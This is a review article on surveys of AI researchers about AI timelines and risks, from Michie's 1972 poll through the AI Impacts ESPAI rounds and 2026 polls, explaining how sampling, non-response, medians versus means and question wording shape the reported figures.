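# Surveys of AI researchers on the future of AI

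## What these surveys ask and how to read their numbers

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do certain tasks, or all tasks, how that will affect society, and sometimes what people should do about it. The journal *Nature* printed the results of one such survey in 1973. The large surveys began in 2016, when the research project AI Impacts first ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* it calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind.

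People usually cite the results as a single number, either a year or a percentage. That number depends partly on what researchers believe, but also on whom the organizers contacted, who replied, how the question was worded and how the answers were averaged. These other factors can shift a date by decades.

### Why anyone runs them

Nobody has a model that predicts AI progress as reliably as astronomers' models predict eclipses. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, wanted an objective basis for predicting the field's development. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he reported finding none and settled for recording "samples of subjective opinion". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare expert surveys with prediction markets, models that project from computing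 power, and extrapolation of trends. They conclude that the field still lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to calibrate any of these methods. Language models drafted the text of this review for the research organization RAND, and staff checked and revised it.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of ESPAI, gives two reasons for surveying AI researchers. The first is that people used to assume nobody working in AI worried that it threatened humanity's existence, and a survey can show whether that is true. The second is that every AI policy relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. An accurate measure of opinion is enough for the first purpose, but guiding policy also requires the opinions to predict the future reasonably well, which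 is much harder. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

### When, how bad, and what to do

Timeline questions are about when something will become possible, such as a machine that passes for human in conversation or one that does every job. People can eventually check the answers against what happened, if the wording is precise enough for them to agree on whether the milestone has been reached.

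Other questions are about how good or bad the result will be. In the best-known one, ESPAI asks researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Such answers are hard to test against events, because there is only one outcome to observe and an answer of 5% is consistent with it either way.

Other questions are about what should be done, and their answers never become true or false. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) recounts that the 2024 round asked respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic and whether they would support more research on AI safety. Two people who put the same probability on disaster can still disagree about slowing down, because one cares more about the diseases that faster progress might cure. Questions about "concern" combine predictions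 with value judgments. When Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked in the 2023 survey whether a scenario such as growing inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, a respondent could answer yes because it seemed likely, because it seemed terrible, or because too few people were working on it.

### Nine answers from 25 invented researchers

Suppose 25 people presented papers at a small conference, and an organizer emails them all one question: in how many years will there be a 50% chance that a machine can write a good textbook? Nine reply. Their answers, from shortest to longest, are 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 110 and 300 years.

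The list of 25 is the sampling frame, the list of people from whom the respondents come. The survey can measure only the opinions of the people it covers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a lightly reworded version of ESPAI's extinction question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Some of the gap may come from the new wording, the answer format (ranges instead of free numbers) and the two years in between, but people who attend an event on AI and extinction are also not a random sample.

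The response rate is the share of those invited who took part, here 9 out of 25, or 36%. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently from those who did. This error is called non-response bias. If the 16 who never replied thought the question premature and would each have answered 50 years, the middle answer among all 25 would be 50, but the organizer, who has only nine replies, would report 20.

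Surveys of AI researchers have had response rates between about 4% and 40%. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys of all sorts that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. ESPAI's 15% in 2023 is therefore ordinary, but it leaves plenty of room for bias. Its organizers pay respondents, send reminders, and describe the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on risk have less reason to opt in. They also looked up facts about people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate and on average expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only around a tenth of the population, which limits the resulting bias. The organizers could not look up nonrespondents' opinions about the future, so they could not check whether those differed from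 respondents' opinions.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, here 20 years. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 540 divided by 9, or 60 years. Both are correct, but the mean is three times as large because two people gave very large numbers. If the last person had written 3,000 instead of 300, the mean would have jumped to 360 and the median would have stayed at 20. The same thing happens in real surveys. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked conference attendees when a single AI system could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For a 50% chance, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106. They also treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", which complicates the mean because "never" has no numerical value. To find the median, "never" can be ranked last.

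With probabilities, extreme answers usually pull the mean upward too. The 2023 researchers whose median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5% had a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean also depends on how high the most worried minority's answers are, so readers need to know which one an article is quoting.

Neither figure shows the spread of answers. The middle five of the nine invented researchers gave answers from 10 to 40 years, and all nine ranged from 5 to 300. Another nine who all answered between 18 and 22 years could have the same median, but they would agree much more closely. Spread can come both from each person's own uncertainty and from disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which collects forecasts from a standing group of experts, found that each source accounts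 for roughly half of the total variation.

To illustrate the last term, framing effect, suppose the organizer goes back to the same nine people and asks for the chance that the textbook-writing machine arrives within 20 years. Five of them earlier put their 50% point at 20 years or sooner, and five put it at 20 years or later (the person in the middle belongs to both groups), so the median reply ought to be exactly 50%. If it is 30% instead, even though nobody has learned anything new about machines, the difference is a framing effect, a change in the answers caused by the form of the question. Survey writers call the original version a fixed-probabilities question, because respondents give the year for a stated probability, and the follow-up a fixed-years question. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the event stays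 the same.

### What a 50% year means

The invented researcher who gave 20 years for a 50% chance might also put a 10% chance on the machine arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance on its arriving within 100. These are three points on one curve, which shows the probability that the machine has arrived by each year. She thinks arrival in any particular year is unlikely, including year 20, because her curve rises by an average of less than three percentage points a year before then and half a point a year between years 20 and 100. Her curve is consistent with the machine arriving in year 8, since she gave more than a 10% chance to its arriving by then, and also with its not having arrived by year 60.

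A single forecast of this kind is therefore nearly impossible to refute, but many forecasts from one person are easier to judge. If the person's probabilities are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their 50% years.

The most quoted result of the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task, if science continues undisrupted. A headline saying that researchers expect such machines in 2047 omits the 10% chance by 2027, the 50% chance that they come after 2047 or never, and the condition about science. It also omits that the forecast combines many people's probability curves, which can shift the year slightly. In the 2018 conference survey, the plain median of 50 years became 56 when Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined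 the respondents' full curves.

### Builders as forecasters

Researchers who are excellent at training neural networks may still be poor at predicting when AI will replace surgeons. Forecasters improve with feedback, which a weather forecaster gets the next day but someone forecasting AI in 2060 may never get. The answer also depends on chip supply, investment, regulation and what surgeons do, which together go well beyond any one researcher's specialty. Experts' record in politics is only modestly encouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, as reported in Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI*, told a conference that their judgment is right only about 65 to 70% of the time. The same article raises a more basic concern, that precise predictions about the growth of knowledge may be impossible in principle. Someone who could describe next decade's key discovery in detail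 would already have done most of the work of making it.

AI Impacts points out that answers to many of its survey questions vary so widely that individual respondents must, on average, be fairly inaccurate. If nine people give answers spread from 5 to 300 years, most of them will be far off whatever happens. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, report Grace's own view that such guesses are only weak evidence.

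These surveys provide some evidence about the future of AI, though it is weak. Researchers know what their colleagues are trying and which methods have stalled, which should help them most in forecasting tasks a few years away. When many people answer, errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a group can be more accurate than its typical member. It is doubtful how much this helps here, because AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. Comparing rounds of a repeated survey can also help. ESPAI's questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, so a shift between rounds may show that something changed researchers' minds, even if the dates are all too early or too late by some unknown amount.

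### The first polls

Michie's 1972 poll surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mistakenly describe them as participants in a lecture series at University College London, but those lectures were the basis of Michie's article. The poll asked how many years it would take until a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level, and when significant industrial spin-off would come. It also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered this question thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

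AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the answers on human-level intelligence split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. It also notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. She uses the result to dispute the popular story that early AI researchers always thought success was close, and she seems right about this group. The median is rough because there were apparently only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years had to round. The poll also attached no probability to the year, so we can't tell whether "50 years" meant an even chance or near certainty.

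Hardly anyone repeated the exercise for more than three decades. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes two polls from the 2000s that show how much results can depend on who is asked. In 2006, a poll at the AI@50 conference asked a handpicked group of academics when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. A year later, the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked a similar question online, and most of the 888 responses predicted human-level AI within 50 years.

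The same three authors ran their own poll in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). They questioned 21 participants, including six doctoral students and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. The poll covered four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems like a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. Unlike Michie's respondents, they gave years for several levels of confidence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the medians for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 50% figure is slightly uncertain because the questionnaire asked for a "best estimate", which at least one participant seems not to have taken to mean a 50% chance.

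Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) concluded in *How long until human-level AI?* that most experts expected human-level AI within the coming decades, though they disagreed about which milestone would come first. Assuming an extra $100 billion a year in funding moved their dates by only a few years. Opinions on the danger varied. The organizers asked for the chance of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company, and four of the 21 respondents put it above 60% in all three cases. The survey's obvious weakness is its sample, because people who travel to a conference on building general intelligence have mostly decided already that it can be built. AI Impacts suspects that this made the dates too early.

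### The surveys since 2012

Later organizers asked more people, and most defined their populations more carefully. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Some recent projects use formats other than a one-off questionnaire. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) answers new questions every month. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views.

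The response rates in the table are not strictly comparable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues divided the number of completed questionnaires by the number of addresses of people who had already agreed in person to take part, which inflates their 40.4% rate, whereas ESPAI's rates come from unsolicited emails. Portfolio gives 2,052 replies for 2024, of which 1,580 remained after the organizers removed people they had invited by mistake. A dash marks a missing figure.

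| Fieldwork | Organizer or study | Population | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Müller and Bostrom | Highly cited AI authors, members of a Greek AI association, attendees of specialist conferences | 170 | 31% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts and partners | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | above 15% |
| Published 2018 | Walsh | AI and robotics experts; readers of a news article | 301 experts, 548 readers | – |
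| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of three AI conferences | 164 | 40.4% |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machine-learning researchers | – | – |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | Authors at the same six | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% |
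| Published 2025 | O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | more than 4,000 | 4% |
| 2025 | Field and colleagues | Researchers at AI companies and universities | 25 | – |
| 2025 onward | Forecasting Research Institute | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, skilled forecasters | – | – |
| Published 2026 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Experts on AI risk | 272 | – |

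## Polls of selected groups, from 2012 to 2026

People who already think about distant machine intelligence, such as the audience of a specialist conference, are easy to find and tend to reply to surveys. But, as with the AGI-09 poll, their answers may differ considerably from those of the field as a whole. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reports each group's answers separately, so readers can see how large the difference is.

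### Four groups and one questionnaire

The four groups surveyed already held different views about AI. People who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI mostly did no technical work and often distrusted claims of easy progress. People at two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks, mostly did technical work and wanted the field to go back to building general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted these events, so both groups knew who was asking. The members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field probably didn't know. Anyone who belonged to several groups filled in the form once and was counted in each, so the 170 answers probably come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

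The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". ESPAI later used the same name for something much harder, a machine that does every task better than human workers and costs less. Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they thought phrases like "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would put some people off. They later wished they had defined "most". It could mean most occupations or the jobs held by most workers, and a machine might be able to do one but not the other.

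Respondents estimated the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. The table shows the medians.

| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
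| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The pooled median year for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as the median for the AGI conferences. The other three groups have medians of 2048 or later. The AGI attendees received 20% of the invitations but sent in 42% of the answers, while the Greek association received 46% and sent in 15%. Weighting each group's median by its share of invitations gives an average of about 2048. This is only a rough estimate, since a proper reweighted median needs the individual answers. The paper's abstract gives the year for a 50% chance as "around 2040-2050", which describes the four groups better than 2040 alone.

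This gap is easy to overstate. The medians differ by ten years, but the mean 50% years are nearly the same, 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the most-cited authors, because the mean gives full weight to a few very late answers. The groups are also small. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg asked 35 people a similar question at another conference on machine intelligence in 2011, and the median answer was 2050, ten years later than the AGI attendees' median in 2012. That difference is as large as the one between the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors, though some of it may come from the 2011 wording, "human-level machine intelligence", which sounds like a higher bar.

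Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages, which makes the published dates slightly earlier. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% year and 28 did for the 90% year. Ranking those 28 last would push the 90% median some way past 2075. Some respondents also seem to have filled in the form carelessly. In an earlier question about promising research approaches, about 18% ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 1% said there would never be even a 10% chance of it.

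### What comes after, and whether it is good

The groups differed much more on what would follow HLMI. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents gave the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of it, and within 30 years. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In the table, the figures on superintelligence are medians and those on outcomes are means. The "good" column is the sum of the two favorable options.

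| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Good | Neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

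The AGI attendees thought superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI very likely, while the most-cited authors gave it even odds. The attendees also gave higher probabilities to both extreme outcomes. Their figure for existential catastrophe was three times that of the most-cited authors, and they gave an "extremely good" outcome 28%, compared with the most-cited authors' 20%.

Means are easier to reweight than medians. Weighting each group by the number of invitations it received lowers the mean probability of existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%, and that of any bad outcome from 31% to about 25%. Differences in response rates between groups therefore account for about a third of the 18% and roughly a fifth of the 31%, which is the best-known number from this question.

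Müller and Bostrom summarize the result by saying that experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and "quite possibly bad for humanity". But only the AGI attendees were close to confident that superintelligence would follow HLMI. The 31% comes from a question about the long-run effect of HLMI, so it also reflects the answers of any respondents who doubted that superintelligence would ever follow.

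Answers to the question about research approaches may help explain why the groups diverged. Among the AGI attendees, 46% thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) might be among the main contributors to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did.

### The people who refused

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, declined to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. He had a point, at least about the invitation. The letter to the most-cited authors said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, whereas ESPAI's invitations mention only the future of AI progress. Anyone who thought superintelligence a silly topic could tell from the book's title what sort of project this was. The letter also asked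 skeptics to answer anyway and conceded that the poll would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied, but 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply.

Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what the people who hadn't replied thought. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two were most-cited authors, who put a 50% chance of HLMI at about 2025, 25 years before their group's median. The third, from Thessaloniki, gave a date between that group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support here for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they acknowledge that three answers can't settle much. The check also missed most of the people it was meant to reach, since 25 of the 28 still didn't respond, and anyone who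 agreed with Dreyfus was probably among them.

### A summit on existential risk

A February 2026 poll covered a narrower group, the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The summit is a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead or shape work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Its organizers questioned attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organizers acknowledge that publishing only the answers of those who consented adds to the bias from the guest list.

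Among the summit's respondents, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Nobody said less than 5%, which was the median in ESPAI in 2023. Portfolio gives an ESPAI median of 10% for 2024. The questions don't match exactly, because ESPAI asks about AI and sets no deadline, while the summit's question covered every cause up to 2100. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction alone below 10%, and another would not have counted a future in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many human values.

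The median 50% year for AGI was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. Several people said that including physical jobs had made their dates later.

Much of this close agreement would come from who was invited, even if the respondents had no special knowledge. A person who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to make AI risk a career, and people who work on AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. One critic of the poll complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by leading members of the same circle to read, and then presented the answers as the views of "leaders and key thinkers".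 One of the organizers accepted that the guest list leaned a certain way but thought that many people had answered before reading the memos. The published answers don't show whether they had.

For other purposes the narrow guest list is an advantage. The poll also asked where people working on existential risk should direct more resources, and 43 of the 59 wanted more for the danger that some group of humans uses AI to seize power. On the danger of misaligned AI itself taking over, the average answer leaned very slightly towards spending less. Only 15% put technical safety research among the fields most in need of significantly more money or people. An outsider would hardly have guessed this from the 25% figure. The attendees have some say in how the money is spent, so their priorities are worth knowing even if nobody else shares them. (The question was a little ambiguous, since some may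 have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.)

### 103 researchers and a news site

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, they had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. On paper, this group is far broader than the summit's. But neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives a response rate or explains how Cybernews found the respondents. The same description could fit people recruited by emailing 10,000 authors or by posting a link on social media, and those methods would produce very different samples.

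Of the 103 people Cybernews surveyed, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. Even if Cybernews had chosen these people at random, sampling error would leave the true share who think AGI exists anywhere between about 14% and 30%.

None of the 59 people at the summit gave a year before 2027 for a 50% chance of AGI, although they belong to a circle known for expecting AGI early. Differing definitions probably explain most of the gap between this poll and the Cybernews one. Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The system need not do physical work or replace anyone, and respondents could decide for themselves how wide the range had to be. AI also advanced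 in the eight months between the polls. There is therefore no good reason to conclude from these results that ordinary researchers expect AGI sooner than the specialists do.

Of the 103 respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have said both. The two answers are compatible because a breakthrough could come soon or, in some respondents' view, may have come already. This overlap suggests that saying AGI needs a breakthrough is poor evidence that someone expects a long wait.

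Alliancy reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Portfolio gives a comparable share, 51%, for extinction or disempowerment in ESPAI's 2024 round. The questions were worded differently, but the rough agreement is mildly reassuring about the Cybernews sample. Nearly half of the 103 respondents also expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. As the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, and only 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

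More than half of respondents to the Cybernews poll wanted frontier development slowed (39.2%) or temporarily suspended (15.7%). In an earlier poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, The Decoder reports. The results are closer than they seem, because possibly few people in either poll wanted a full stop, and the question put to the society's members did not offer the option of slowing down. The timing may also have mattered, since the Cybernews poll followed the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

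### Who the "AI experts" are

The headline of Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, calls these 103 people "AI researchers", but Playtech warns that the poll does not represent a consensus of the scientific community. Better-documented groups are also given broader labels. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) calls the 272 people in a study of AI risks "international AI risk experts" in its opening sentence and "AI experts" in the next, which adds that they came from industry, academia, government and the community. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) calls them "global experts". Dropping the word "risk" matters because people who specialize in a danger have usually decided that it deserves their time.

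Selection can also favor optimists. Company leaders expect powerful AI sooner than many academics do. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge University, suggests in Fortune (2025) that this is because people who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to work for companies that are spending heavily on them. A poll of company staff would therefore have much the same problem as a poll of safety researchers. Readers couldn't tell from the answers whether people changed their minds as they learned more about the subject or already held their views when they chose the job.

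The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some refused to give an estimate because too little is known. The three professors made up 6% of the sample, and their answers were not fully independent because they had discussed the question with each other.

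Surveying a wider group of researchers doesn't always change the result. When ESPAI expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, respondents from the four new venues answered much like those from the original two. Researchers publish in these venues to report technical results, regardless of their views on the long-term future.

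## The 2016 and 2019 surveys and their tests of timeline wording

For the first ESPAI, in 2016, the organizers invited everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report that 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted responded (21%). A random sample of nonrespondents had on average 65% more citations than respondents and had started their doctorates about two and a half years earlier. These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, because among respondents neither citations nor seniority predicted when they expected human-level machines.

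The organizers randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the questions, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs on average. If their answers differ by decades, the wording is almost certainly the reason. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organizers expected the phrasing to bias the answers in ways they couldn't foresee, and hoped that using several phrasings would even this out. They found two very large biases.

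### Every task and every occupation

Most respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

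Both groups read instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A job therefore counts as automatable if someone could build a machine to do it, even if no employer ever uses one.

Given these definitions, FAOL should not come later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a dentist's job, so that occupation is fully automatable. The same goes for every other occupation. FAOL might come earlier than HLMI if some tasks belong to nobody's job. A consistent person should therefore think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

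Respondents instead predicted that FAOL would come much later than HLMI. The aggregate forecast, which combines all respondents' probability curves, gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years of 2016 (by 2061) and FAOL a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). For a 10% chance, the figures were 9 and 20 years.

The gap is just as clear in the simple medians that AI Impacts published, so it does not depend on how the organizers combined the curves. Half of the respondents gave years for stated probabilities (left half of the table), and the other half gave probabilities for stated numbers of years (right half).

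| Milestone | Years to 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| A job the respondent expected to be among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
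| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |

AI Impacts points out that the chance given for HLMI within 20 years was a thousand times higher than for FAOL, 10% against 0.01%. That ratio is fragile. A median of 0.01% means that a large share of the group answered zero or close to it, and one or two different answers could have changed the factor to a hundred or to infinity. It is safer to conclude only that people who saw the word "task" thought HLMI was a real possibility within 20 years, while people who saw "occupation" practically ruled out FAOL.

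The row for AI researchers is stranger still. The people who answered about occupations put a 50% chance of automating their own profession 50 years away, while their colleagues in the other group put machines that can do *everything* 40 years away. There is even a small inconsistency within the occupation group. The median for a job that would be among the last to go was 100 years, but the median for all jobs was 90. (The paper's appendix gives 100 years for FAOL as well, so perhaps too much shouldn't be made of this.)

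### Why jobs seem further away than tasks

The gap appeared again in 2022 and 2023, and it was more than sixty years in all three rounds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the organizers write that they do not know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations.

One is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL group reached the question about all occupations, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just thought about why a surgeon would be hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". In its first summary of the results, AI Impacts described the gap as an effect of asking about specific jobs. But the 2016 design can't separate the effect of the order from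 that of the wording. That would take two more groups, one that answers about FAOL without the examples and one that works through the examples and then answers about HLMI. The 2023 round kept the same order, so it couldn't separate them either.

Another possible explanation for the later FAOL date is that the two wordings bring different work to mind. "Occupation" may suggest physical work such as lifting, driving and stitching, whereas "task" may make an AI researcher think of the things researchers test software on. The later date would then mostly reflect doubts about robots. The survey answers give some reason to doubt this explanation. In 2023, respondents' suggestions for the last occupations to be automated fell most often under computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Respondents who were worried mainly about robots'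 manual skill would presumably have named manual trades such as plumbing. AI research, which needs little manual skill, also had a later date than HLMI in 2016.

Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. Hospitals could keep employing surgeons for decades after a machine can do the work, and this distinction is easier to forget when the question is about jobs. The organizers told respondents to consider feasibility in the definition for the occupation questions and reminded them when they named a last job, but people skim questionnaires, and some may have missed both instructions.

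Finally, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who expected a great war or a ban on AI research had a reason to give a later date for FAOL. This probably explains little of the gap, since a very large number of respondents would have to expect a very long interruption to produce it.

The rounds up to 2023 tested none of these explanations by random assignment. The organizers had only informal impressions from trying out the questions on people beforehand, which gave rise to the ideas about physical work and adoption. Several causes may well combine.

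It is also unclear which date is closer to what researchers believe. The occupation questions make people think for longer, which usually helps, but a few hard examples can also make the whole problem look harder than it is. Many respondents may have had no settled belief about a date so far away and made one up on the spot, based on what the question mentioned. If so, they had no prior estimate for the wording to distort.

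### The same question in years and in percentages

The organizers also split each group by question format. Half got fixed-probabilities questions, with chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and half got fixed-years questions. For HLMI, the stated times were 10, 20 and 40 years, although the organizers had meant the last to be 50 and attributed the difference to a typo.

Suppose a researcher answers the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI with the medians from the table, which are 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. A month later, having forgotten her numbers, she answers the fixed-years question and again gives the medians, which are 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40.

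Her two answers for year 10 are compatible, but her later ones differ. She first thought the chance would reach 10% in year 15, and now she thinks year 20. For year 40, she first gave a 50% chance and now gives 30%. Her second set of answers rises by one percentage point a year between years 20 and 40, and at that pace it would reach 50% in year 60. That would move her 50% year from 2056 to 2076, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

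Each respondent saw only one format for a given question, so the survey shows that the two halves of the sample disagreed on average, but not how many individuals would contradict themselves if asked both ways.

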